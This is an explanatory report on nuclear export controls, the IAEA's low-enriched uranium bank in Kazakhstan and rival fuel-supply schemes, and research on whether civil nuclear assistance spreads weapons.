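Suppliers should also provide enrichment plants on black-box terms where possible, so that the recipient cannot copy them. These guidelines are not legally binding either. A state that meets every criterion still has no right to buy, because each supplier decides for itself and can consider other matters, such as regional stability.

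### The exemption for India

Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had required comprehensive safeguards for nearly all nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. India could not meet this condition because it had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. In September 2008, after pressure from the United States, the group exempted India, which allowed member states to sell India reactors and fuel for safeguarded civil plants.

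In return, India promised to separate its civil and military plants, put the civil ones under safeguards and adopt an Additional Protocol. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology. Supporters argued that this put more of India's nuclear industry under inspection. Critics replied that imported fuel would let India use more of its own scarce uranium for weapons.

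India's exemption revived an old complaint among NPT members. At the first review conference in 1975, several non-nuclear-weapon states complained that countries outside the treaty could import nuclear equipment without opening all their peaceful activities to inspection, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. The 1992 rule had largely dealt with this complaint, but the exemption gave India most of the trade benefits of membership without the obligation to give up nuclear weapons. The 2011 criteria restored part of members' advantage, because a state outside the NPT cannot qualify for enrichment or reprocessing technology.

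The case for the exemption was strongest if India would never have joined the NPT anyway, which was very likely. The main drawback was that the exemption weakened the rule. A government deciding whether to stay in the treaty could see that the suppliers might change their terms for a large, friendly country that had defied them for long enough.

### American agreements to forgo both steps

The United States can go further than the supplier groups by asking a partner not to enrich or reprocess at all. Under section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, it needs an agreement with a country before it can export reactors or fuel there. Specialists call a promise to forgo both enrichment and reprocessing the "gold standard". The UAE accepted it in 2009 and then built the Arab world's first nuclear power plant. Under its agreement, the United States will not give any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the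 Middle East better terms, and the UAE can seek changes if that happens.

Saudi Arabia has long resisted the same promise. It signed an agreement with the United States on 22 July 2026 after more than a decade of talks, according to National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation*. De Guzman (2026) reports in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* that the agreement could open the way to enrichment in the kingdom. Unusually, the text is classified, so outsiders cannot tell what conditions would apply.

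President Trump submitted the civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress on 24 August. Under American law, it can take effect unless Congress rejects it within 90 days in session. But the day after the signing, Trump added another condition, that Saudi Arabia normalise relations with Israel. The Saudis say they would first need a clear path to a Palestinian state, according to AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026).

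If the agreement allows enrichment, the UAE will have a good case for being released from its own promise not to enrich uranium. A supplier can persuade one country to accept limits by promising that its neighbours will get no better terms, but if it later makes an exception for a neighbour, the first country may stop accepting those limits.

### What Article IV entitles a state to

Countries that object to these limits read Article IV as covering enrichment and reprocessing, and stress that the right it recognizes applies "without discrimination". Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have enrichment plants but no nuclear weapons, so a ban on newcomers would divide non-weapon states by when they built their plants, regardless of their conduct since. This would add to the existing division between weapon states and the rest. The objectors also resent that suppliers write the rules among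 themselves.

They can cite several review conferences. In 1990 a committee of NPT members asked the Zangger Committee to ensure that its rules did not hamper peaceful programmes. The president's review of the 2010 conference, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026), says that others should respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle and calls for eliminating "undue constraints" on cooperation.

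Suppliers reply that the right depends on meeting the treaty's other obligations, which, according to the 2010 review, include accepting safeguards. They also distinguish the freedom to develop a technology from a right to buy it from a particular seller. Many states told the 2010 conference that export controls help trade, because suppliers share more when they are confident that nobody will misuse the technology.

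The suppliers are right that a state's freedom to build something does not oblige anyone else to sell it. That justifies refusing to export a centrifuge plant, but not stopping a state in good standing from building its own under safeguards. Article IV also contains some duty to share, so refusing every newcomer regardless of its record would be hard to defend. The 2011 criteria are easier to defend because a state can meet most of them through its own conduct. A promise like the UAE's is also compatible with the treaty, since a state may agree not to use a right in exchange for something it values more.

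The dispute was still holding up talks between the United States and Iran in late 2026. In October an Iranian official said American recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium was a "red line", but that the two sides could discuss the scale of enrichment later, according to Mint's *Iran-US war*. This left room for a compromise in which the United States accepted the principle and Iran accepted a low limit.

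One such plan appeared the following month. The Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that the United States had agreed to a Pakistani and Qatari proposal for enrichment to 3.67% inside Iran, the same limit as in the 2015 nuclear deal (Weiss, 2026, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*). Iran would dilute its 60% uranium and readmit inspectors. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither government had confirmed it. On 20 November, Araqchi said that Iran's enriched uranium must stay in the country but that "a fair solution" was possible (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium*).

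## Fuel banks and guarantees of supply

Other governments besides Iran have a reason to distrust foreign suppliers. In 1977 Canada stopped shipping uranium to Western Europe and Japan, though they were friendly states, until they accepted stricter terms. A power station needs fuel for decades, so a government that fears a political cut-off has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could later make weapon material. A fuel bank is meant to remove that reason by holding a reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU) that eligible states may buy when their normal supply fails for non-commercial reasons.

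### From the talks of the 1980s to the votes of 2009 to 2011

The IAEA's Board first tried to settle the problem by negotiation, setting up a Committee on Assurances of Supply in 1980. The committee met until 1987 and then suspended its work without a result. The agency's 2005 expert group concluded that this and similar efforts had failed mainly because governments could not agree which non-proliferation commitments should entitle a state to take part.

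ElBaradei reopened the question in 2003 by calling for a new approach to enrichment and reprocessing. About a dozen proposals followed over the next four years, according to Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel supply from 2003 to 2012. His *From "Atoms for Peace" to an IAEA Nuclear Fuel Bank* traces the idea back to Eisenhower's speech. In June 2007 ElBaradei sorted the options into three levels. Buyers would rely first on the market, then on promises by enrichment companies and their governments, and finally on a reserve under IAEA control.

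In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel reserve, on condition that the IAEA raise another $100 million. Governments had pledged that much by May 2009, but the following month developing countries on the IAEA's Board blocked further work. They refused to support anything that might endanger their right to develop their own fuel cycle, and India reportedly led the opposition, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009).

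Russia forced a decision that November by requesting a vote on its own plan for a reserve at Angarsk in Siberia. The Board usually decides by consensus, but it voted on this plan and on the two that followed.

| Proposal | Date | For | Against | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian reserve at Angarsk | 27 November 2009 | 23 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| IAEA LEU Bank | 3 December 2010 | 28 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
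| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance | 10 March 2011 | 26 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

A diplomat quoted in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* gave the figures for Angarsk, and AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011) gives those for the British scheme. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010) reports that four of the eight states that had opposed Angarsk (Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela) abstained on the IAEA bank. A fifth, Pakistan, did not vote. The opposition had therefore softened, but the totals are not directly comparable because the Board's membership had also changed.

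### The bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA LEU Bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU) as uranium hexafluoride. It has its own store at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The first 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019 and the other 28 on 10 December, according to the IAEA. The stock is enough for the first core of a typical 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, or for three reloads. The French company Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom supplied the uranium in what was then the agency's largest purchase, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*.

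Donors provided $150 million to set up the bank and run it for at least 20 years. The IAEA lists $50 million from NTI, $49 million from the United States, up to €25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, $5 million from Norway and $400,000 from Kazakhstan. None of it comes from the agency's regular budget.

The IAEA owns the uranium. Kazakhstan leases the building to the agency for one euro a year, pays for safeguards and is responsible for safety and security. The plant's technical staff may enter the building without the agency's permission only in an emergency.

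A state can buy from the bank only if it meets five conditions, which the IAEA sets out as follows:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant;
- the state cannot get LEU on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will cover the LEU it buys;
- the agency's latest annual safeguards report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material;
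- the Board is not considering any safeguards issue in that state.

The Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed. The buyer pays the full cost of replacing what it takes, so the donors' money does not subsidise its fuel. A state does not have to give up enrichment or promise never to start it.

The conditions exclude some states that have had particular trouble with suppliers. India has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. Iran has one, but the Board has been considering its case for most of the time since 2003. Iran therefore could not replace its own enrichment with fuel from the bank without first settling its dispute with the agency.

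Some specialists nevertheless thought the conditions too weak. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, criticised an early draft in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* because it did not require comprehensive safeguards. He also wanted buyers to have an Additional Protocol, because the agency can report that no declared material has gone missing even when it has unanswered questions about undeclared material. The Board required comprehensive safeguards but not the protocol.

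Goldschmidt was also concerned about the trigger in the draft, which covered only disruptions unrelated to "technical or commercial considerations" and expected the Director General to judge the cause. The agency doesn't know the terms of fuel contracts, and arbitrators can take months or years to decide who broke one. The final wording refers instead to "exceptional circumstances", so the Director General need not decide a contract dispute, but he must still judge which circumstances are exceptional and whether the state has nowhere else to buy fuel.

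### Whose permission the agency needs

A reserve offers little assurance if the country that made the uranium can forbid its sale. Suppliers normally attach conditions, called flags, to nuclear material, and these often include a right to approve any transfer to another state. In 2009 ElBaradei proposed buying only material whose conditions did not conflict with the bank's purpose.

Some supplier states later argued that the agency would have to respect their flags and ask for their consent. The agency's staff refused, according to Rauf, and pointed out that Russia had already authorised the IAEA to pass on LEU from Angarsk. However, the Board-approved model contract for buyers makes the LEU subject to conditions the agency needs in order to meet its obligations to the states where the material originated or was processed. Rauf takes this to mean the agency's own rules, not national export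 controls. That reading fits the purpose of the bank, but a reluctant supplier could cite the wording to argue otherwise.

### A request from disruption to delivery

Suppose a state has one 1,000-megawatt reactor, and its enrichment supplier cancels a delivery because of a diplomatic dispute. The state would need to take the following steps.

1. It looks for another seller. Companies in China, France, Russia and the United States sell enrichment, as does Urenco, so the state must show that none of them will help.
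2. It asks the Director General for LEU, and he checks the five conditions.
3. It signs a supply agreement with the IAEA. It promises to use the LEU only to make fuel for the affected power plant, to apply the agency's safety standards and to protect the material from theft. It may not enrich the LEU further, reprocess it or pass it on without the agency's consent.
4. It pays in advance for a reload of about 30 tonnes, a third of the stock.
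5. The Ulba plant prepares 20 cylinders and hands them over. From that point the state owns the LEU and is responsible for transport and accidents.
6. A train takes the cylinders through Russia or China, with which the agency has transit agreements. The French shipment to Kazakhstan took more than four weeks in the other direction.
7. A fuel manufacturer turns the hexafluoride into powder, presses it into pellets and seals them in rods that fit the state's reactor.

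The value the IAEA put on the Angarsk reserve in 2010, about $250 million for 120 tonnes, gives a rough idea of the bill:

30 × $250 million / 120 ≈ $62 million

The price today would depend on the market, and the state would have to pay for transport and fabrication as well.

Fabrication is the weakest part of the arrangement, because the IAEA supplies only the LEU. Few countries make fuel rods, and none has promised to make them for the bank's customers, as the news agency Trend pointed out when the Board approved the plan. Fuel assemblies also differ between reactor designs, so if the country that built a state's reactor refuses to supply it, the state may have LEU but nobody ready to turn it into usable fuel.

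Ukraine illustrates the difficulty. According to NTI, its co-founder, the former US senator Sam Nunn, argued that the bank could help Ukraine if Russia cut off its fuel. But Ukraine's reactors are Russian-designed, and it mainly needed another maker of fuel assemblies. The American company Westinghouse eventually took over after years of testing its fuel in Ukrainian reactors. A state that began looking for a new supplier only after a cut-off would probably run out of fuel before the replacement was ready.

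As a partial remedy, Britain suggested that governments could extend its own scheme to fuel fabrication. Kazakhstan already makes fuel assemblies with French technology for Chinese customers, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026), but such fuel would help only states whose reactors can use it. Operators can protect themselves better by keeping a spare reload of finished fuel at the plant, as Kazakhstan plans to do for its own future reactors.

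### The Russian, American and British schemes

Three national schemes work alongside the IAEA's bank. Britain's original name for its proposal was the enrichment bond.

| | IAEA LEU Bank | Angarsk reserve | American Assured Fuel Supply | British Nuclear Fuel Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | IAEA | Russia, until handover at St Petersburg | US Department of Energy | No reserve |
| Quantity | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes | About 230 tonnes | Whatever the buyer's contract covers |
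| Trigger | Exceptional disruption, with no other source | Refusal by normal suppliers for reasons other than technical or commercial ones | Disruption, with no other source on the market | None; the promise applies while the agreement is in force |
| Main conditions | Comprehensive safeguards and no open safeguards issue | The same, for non-nuclear-weapon states only | Proof of need and, for foreign buyers, a US export licence | NPT membership, comprehensive safeguards and no open safeguards issue |
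| Who decides | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General | US government | Supplier's government, once the Director General has confirmed eligibility |

Russia had the full 120 tonnes in place by November 2010. The uranium is enriched to between 2% and 4.95%, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place*. Russia pays for storage and safeguards. A buyer would pay the market price, and the money would go towards refilling the reserve. Russia would transfer ownership to the IAEA at the port of St Petersburg, and the IAEA would immediately transfer it to the buyer. Formally, Russia has no say over individual sales, but the uranium is stored in Siberia and would have to cross thousands of kilometres of Russian territory before the IAEA took ownership.

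The American reserve is the largest. It comes from 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium, which the United States began diluting in 2007 (Federal Register, 2011). Its source resembles that in Italy's 1968 proposal, but American power stations can also draw on the reserve, and the Department of Energy judges each request itself. The department asks foreign buyers for evidence that they cannot get low-enriched uranium in time, and whether they have unresolved safeguards issues with the IAEA (Federal Register, 2013). The United States also has an open veto through the export licence.

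Under Britain's scheme, which involves no stockpile, a supplier's government signs an agreement with the buyer's government and the IAEA, promising not to interrupt an existing enrichment contract. It issues the export licence once the IAEA's Director General confirms that the buyer is eligible. The model text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), allows the supplier's government to revoke the licence only if its international obligations or published licensing standards require this. It may then ask for the material back.

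This would stop a government from making new demands during a dispute. It is also cheap, and it protects the original contract, so the buyer's arrangements for fabrication can continue. However, the government writes its own licensing standards, and the agreement lasts no more than three years, while a country planning a reactor needs assurance for much longer.

The Russian reserve at Angarsk and the American reserve are most useful when a supplier other than the reserve's owner has refused to supply. A country that Russia or the United States has cut off will have little confidence in that supplier's reserve. Only the IAEA's bank has an owner with no commercial or diplomatic quarrel with the buyer, which is a good reason to have it even though it is the smallest of the three.

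### How the bank differs from the fund requested in 1968

The non-nuclear-weapon states that met in Geneva in 1968 also asked for a store of fissionable material under the IAEA, but for a different purpose.

| | Fund requested in 1968 | IAEA LEU Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Regular supply for nuclear development | Emergency supply for an existing power plant |
| Source of material | Nuclear powers, "in adequate quantities" | Purchases with donors' money |
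| Price | "Reasonable" | Full cost of replacement |
| Holder | Not specified | IAEA |
| Who qualifies | Non-nuclear-weapon states, particularly developing countries | States with comprehensive safeguards and no open safeguards issue |
| When states can buy | Not limited to emergencies | After all other sources have failed |
| Help with the cost of projects | Separate programmes, paid for mainly by the nuclear powers | None |

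The bank protects countries against being refused fuel, whereas the fund was a way of sharing the benefits of nuclear energy. A country that cannot afford a reactor gets nothing from the bank. Nor does a country with only a research reactor, because the supply agreement limits the low-enriched uranium to power plants. About 30 countries had nuclear power in 2015, so most of the IAEA's members had no use for the bank.

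The bank is also no larger than the suppliers' original pledges. Even if all of its uranium were at 4.95%, the highest level Rauf mentions, the uranium-235 would weigh

90,000 kg × 0.0495 ≈ 4,460 kg

compared with the 5,140 kg pledged in 1959. The main improvement is that the agency has the material in its own store and can sell it without waiting for a supplier to deliver. Like the old pledges, the bank offers no guarantee of fuel over a reactor's lifetime.

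The bank's conditions are much stricter than the project safeguards that would have applied to the fund. The bank requires comprehensive safeguards, so in practice almost all the states that can use it are non-nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. This gives them a small advantage in return for accepting controls.

Brazil and Pakistan, which had asked for the most in 1968, showed little enthusiasm for the new schemes and voted against the Angarsk fuel reserve. By then, both had their own enrichment plants.

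### Whether anyone has used the reserves

*IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, in The Astana Times, reports an interview in which the Ulba plant said nobody had requested low-enriched uranium from the IAEA's bank since it opened. *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Вологодская, 2026), an article in a Kazakh newspaper, reports that all 60 cylinders were still in place in January 2026. Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* reports that the stock was still 90 tonnes in May. There is also no public record up to late 2026 of a sale from the Russian or American reserve.

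The bank needs maintenance even when nobody uses it, because the cylinders must remain fit for international transport. To check a cylinder, engineers used to have to empty it, test it with water and refill it. In 2023 and 2024, specialists checked all 60 cylinders with ultrasound instead. An IAEA team reviewed the bank's safety and security in September 2025 and was satisfied, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025).

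The conflict with Iran has also drawn attention to the bank as a possible destination for Iranian uranium. In 2015 Rauf suggested that Iran could give the bank, or sell it cheaply, some of the LEU that that year's nuclear deal required Iran to remove. In 2026 there was talk of sending Iran's 60% enriched uranium to Kazakhstan, but specialists warned that the bank has no legal authority to accept highly enriched uranium. Al Bayan reports that such a plan would need its own legal framework, facilities and funding.

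### Is the bank redundant?

Buyers can normally choose among several competing suppliers, and even the Board acknowledged that the market already provides assurance of supply. When the Angarsk reserve opened, World Nuclear News quoted the view that a refusal by every possible source was very unlikely, but that the reserve might still give some comfort to governments that felt vulnerable. India's experience partly supports this view, since France took over fuelling the Tarapur reactors in the early 1980s after the United States stopped.

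The bank may still be worthwhile even though it has had no customers, just as fire insurance is worthwhile for people whose houses never burn down. It is also cheap. Spread over 20 years, the $150 million cost is about $7.5 million a year, and the bank still owns uranium worth a large part of the original sum.

A more serious weakness is that the bank could help very few states at once. It holds three reloads, while the market provides more than 380 each year. Rauf presents this as an advantage, because such a small stock cannot distort the market. But a stock that small also could not replace a major exporter. If Russia stopped selling enrichment abroad, many states would need fuel at the same time, and the first three could empty the bank. The agency would then struggle to refill it, because it would be buying in the same disrupted market. The bank is suited to a dispute between one buyer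 and its suppliers, which is the risk it was designed for.

It is hard to judge whether the IAEA's fuel bank discourages countries from enriching uranium. The bank could only change the plans of a government that was worried enough about its fuel supply to consider building an enrichment plant, but still trusted the IAEA and met its conditions. Few governments fit that description. The UAE donated to the bank and gave up enrichment, but it did so a decade before the uranium arrived. Saudi Arabia remained interested in enrichment after the bank opened. Even Kazakhstan, which hosts the bank, wants more than it offers and is planning a national uranium reserve that may include low-enriched uranium.

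### A veto in disguise

Critics can also object that the bank moves the power to refuse fuel from the supplier to the IAEA's Board. A state loses access once the Board is considering a safeguards issue in that state, even if nobody has proved a breach. Supplier states sit on the Board, and a government that has stopped selling fuel to a country because it suspects that country's intentions is likely to raise the same suspicions there. The country could then lose both its normal supply and its access to the bank.

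No single supplier can block a sale, because the Director General decides using published conditions and the Board does not have to approve each request. It would also be reckless for the agency to sell LEU to a state it was investigating, although LEU is far less dangerous than an enrichment plant. A fairer rule might keep a state eligible until the Board had found a breach, but suppliers would be unlikely to accept it, and Goldschmidt wanted the conditions to be stricter than they are now. The present rule gives a well-behaved state reasonable protection against one hostile supplier, but much less if most of the Board opposes it.

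### Pressure to give up enrichment

The reserves were nearly stopped by the objection that they would erode rights under Article IV of the NPT. Developing countries had heard suppliers call enrichment too sensitive to spread, and they expected that suppliers offering guaranteed fuel would later demand that they do without their own enrichment plants. The Russian news report *Russia, IAEA to sign deal on international nuclear fuel reserve bank* did describe Angarsk as a service for countries that did not want their own fuel cycle, such as Vietnam, Egypt and the UAE.

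The objectors got what they wanted on the legal point. The Board's resolution on Angarsk said it would "in no way" affect these rights, and the IAEA makes a similar commitment for its own bank. Argentina and Brazil can keep enriching uranium and still apply for fuel.

The political pressure is real, however, and the bank's supporters hoped for it. Nunn told Physics Today, in *IAEA launches fuel bank for low enriched uranium*, that he hoped the bank would encourage countries to stay out of enrichment. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, has argued that it forces a government to explain why it would pay for an expensive enrichment plant when it could rely on a guaranteed reserve, according to Al Bayan. That is a fair question for a country with one or two reactors, where a plant would rarely make economic sense. But the government could reasonably answer that the reserve holds three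 reloads for the whole world, does not include fuel fabrication and is closed to any state with an open safeguards issue.

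## Whether civil nuclear assistance spread nuclear weapons

Fuel banks and export limits rest on the belief that some kinds of nuclear help are much safer than others. Political scientists have tested that belief by comparing states that received help with states that did not. They disagree, largely because they counted different kinds of help.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) counts civil cooperation agreements of all kinds and concludes that they spread nuclear weapons. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) examines sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing, and finds that it greatly raised the risk of proliferation. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) compares states with and without power reactors and finds no clear difference in proliferation.

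### How civil help can work both ways

Engineers who run a civil reactor learn skills that a weapons programme also needs, and the reactor makes plutonium. Much of the knowledge comes only from practice. Iraq failed with several methods of enrichment in the 1980s, while Pakistan had an easier time because Chinese technicians stayed until its enrichment plant was fully working. A civil programme also gives a government an innocent reason to buy sensitive equipment, and it creates a nuclear bureaucracy that may lobby for weapons to increase its budget.

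Civil nuclear assistance can also make a weapons programme riskier for the state pursuing it. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors. If a state that imports its fuel tries to build a bomb, its suppliers can stop deliveries and leave it short of electricity. Foreign contractors and inspectors also give intelligence agencies more chances to notice weapons work.

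Sweden experienced both effects. In the late 1940s it designed its civil programme partly to prepare for a bomb, with plutonium as a by-product of generating electricity. But its reactors needed American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that light-water reactors made more financial sense, and these needed American fuel and came with American inspections. Miller considers this dependence a significant reason, though not the only one, why Sweden never built a bomb.

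### Why a correlation may mislead

A government that already wants a bomb may seek civil nuclear help for that reason, as Iran may have done when it asked the IAEA for assistance with its heavy-water reactor at Arak. Civil help and weapons programmes would therefore tend to occur together even if the help did not make weapons programmes more likely.

Suppliers also choose their customers. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) found that strategic interests explain civil nuclear agreements much better than concern about proliferation does. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) similarly found that states are more likely to give sensitive nuclear assistance to a country that shares an enemy with them. A country with a dangerous enemy is therefore more likely to get help and also has more reason to want a bomb.

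The bias can also make reactors look safer than they are. Suppliers may refuse to supply reactors to states they suspect of seeking weapons, as happened to Libya, or power reactors may appeal most to rich, secure countries with little interest in weapons.

Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing states with similar wealth, industry, enemies and allies, but they cannot measure the most important difference, which is how much each government secretly wants a bomb.

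### Agreements on civil cooperation

Fuhrmann collected data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear assistance agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states receiving this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers usually regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. He concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof" and that suppliers should reconsider how much they give.

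The role of security threats fits both Fuhrmann's explanation and the selection problem. Civil help makes a bomb cheaper and a threat gives the government a reason to build one, but threatened states are also the most likely to seek help with a bomb in mind. Fuhrmann supplemented the statistics with case studies of India and Pakistan. Case studies can show whether civil help contributed to a bomb, as it did when India used plutonium from a donated research reactor in its 1974 test, but not how often this happens.

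Counting agreements also has a drawback, because a country can sign one and receive very little. Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but did not begin building a power reactor during the period covered. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which are all among the seven states that Miller counts as having sought weapons without an energy programme. This helps explain how the two studies could reach such different results, because the same country can count as a recipient of civil help in Fuhrmann's study and as a state without nuclear energy in Miller's.

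In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), an exchange in *International Security*, Christoph Bluth, Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor criticized the article Fuhrmann had published in the same journal. Fuhrmann also took part in the exchange.

An earlier result from Kroenig conflicts with Fuhrmann's. States that had ever received foreign help with a research or power reactor appeared less likely to acquire nuclear weapons in every version of Kroenig's analysis, and in some versions the difference was statistically significant. He suggested that the NPT's bargain might be working, with states accepting civil help in place of weapons. That is possible, but selection could produce the same result if suppliers preferred customers they trusted.

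### Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

Kroenig defined sensitive assistance as helping to design or build nuclear weapons, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. He required at least two sources for each case and identified 12 recipients up to 2000: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea.

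He then used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them at a given time. If the model gives sensitive assistance a coefficient *b*, recipients face *e* to the power *b* times the risk of otherwise similar states. In the main model,

e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

so recipients had about eight times the risk. Kroenig tackled selection with two further comparisons. One included only states that already had a weapons programme. The other matched recipients with non-recipients that had similar wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, political systems and trade. His coefficients and standard errors imply the following results.

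| Comparison | Countries | Risk for recipients, as a multiple | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, with statistical controls | 156 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| Only states with weapons programmes | 18 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched states | 48 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

The estimates all point in the same direction, but they are very imprecise. The comparison among states with weapons programmes gives the smallest effect, and it also deals best with selection, because all of those states had shown that they wanted a bomb.

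Nine states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The main result holds if any one of the three is left out, but loses statistical significance if any two are. North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006, has since become the fourth of the 12 recipients to acquire nuclear weapons.

The yes-or-no measure also groups together countries that received very different amounts of help. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Egypt also counts as a recipient, because France helped it with reprocessing in 1980. Yet Kroenig's own account of the cases uses Egypt as an example of a country that failed to get substantial help.

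The suppliers of the three successful recipients wanted to strengthen them militarily, or at least did not mind, so these transfers had little in common with benefit-sharing. The Soviet Union gave China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. China later gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a bomb design.

Japan is closer to that kind of arrangement. It received French reprocessing technology for its civil fuel programme and did not build weapons. Brazil, which received both enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany, sought weapons for a time but never acquired them. Kroenig's evidence therefore shows fairly convincingly that a supplier can help a determined state acquire nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker on what happens when a state with no weapons programme runs a sensitive plant under safeguards.

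### Technical aid from the IAEA

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own assistance. According to Miller, they found that states that received technical aid related to the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

Selection is a particular concern here because the agency responds to requests, and a state that secretly wants a bomb has much more to gain from help with uranium or reprocessing than from a project on cancer treatment or crop breeding. The finding supports closer screening of fuel-cycle projects, which the IAEA's Board applied when it cut the agency's aid to Iran in 2007. It gives no reason to withhold help with medicine or agriculture.

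Miller suggests that this aid might be riskier than a power reactor because a government would lose little if its IAEA project ended, while losing its reactor fuel could be very expensive. Small projects also attract less attention from foreign intelligence agencies.

### Power reactors

Miller compared how often states began to pursue nuclear weapons from 1954 to 2000. He defined a nuclear energy programme as a power reactor in operation or under construction, and also tested a narrower definition that required an operating reactor. Each observation is one country in one year. His percentages imply the following numbers of new weapons programmes.

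| Situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

States with energy programmes started weapons programmes at about 2.5 times the rate of other states under the broader definition, but at a lower rate than other states under the narrower one. Neither difference is statistically significant, because there are so few cases. If each country-year counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval for the broader definition's ratio is about 0.8 to 7.9.

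Miller then controlled for industry, wealth and political conditions. In case weapons programmes lead states to build reactors, he measured the reactors a year before weapons work began. He found no statistically significant effect in any of his nine main models, and in seven the estimated effect of energy programmes was a slight reduction in risk. In a model that used the broader definition and controlled for wealth and industry, a state with an energy programme had 40% higher odds of seeking weapons in a given year. A state above a threshold of industrial capacity had about seven times the odds of one below it.

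The results are sensitive to which countries are included. Without controls for wealth and industry, the broader definition had a positive effect that was close to significant (p = 0.09), but leaving out Iran raised the p-value to 0.26. Iran began building a reactor at Bushehr in 1975, though work had stopped by the time it began its weapons programme during the war with Iraq.

Miller concludes that energy programmes have a "near-zero effect in the aggregate" on proliferation. His evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because the data are also compatible with a fairly large effect in either direction. He acknowledges the limited statistical power but argues that if reactors were a major cause of proliferation, most of his estimates would not be small and negative.

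The histories of individual countries support his view better. Twenty-eight states had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 without ever pursuing weapons. Ten others pursued weapons while they had an energy programme, but five of them had started the weapons programme first. Only Argentina had a power reactor in operation before it began pursuing weapons, and scholars disagree about whether it really wanted a bomb.

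Miller also asked whether an energy programme helps a state finish a bomb once it has decided to seek one. Four of nine states with energy programmes built one, compared with three of eight without. These figures count North Korea as having no energy programme, although an international consortium began building a power reactor there and never completed it. If North Korea is counted as having one, the figures become five of ten and two of seven. Other researchers' lists of weapons programmes produce a smaller gap or reverse it.

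His result does not cover research reactors like the one India used, which he left out because he wanted to study electricity programmes. Many countries have research reactors but no nuclear power stations. Research reactors may therefore deserve stricter conditions than power stations, even though they are much smaller and cheaper.

### Does dependence restrain a state?

Miller tested whether nuclear energy programmes make secret work on nuclear weapons easier to detect. He used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking these weapons.

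| American assessment | Countries with energy programmes | Countries without them |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Got it about right | 37.1% | 33.3% |

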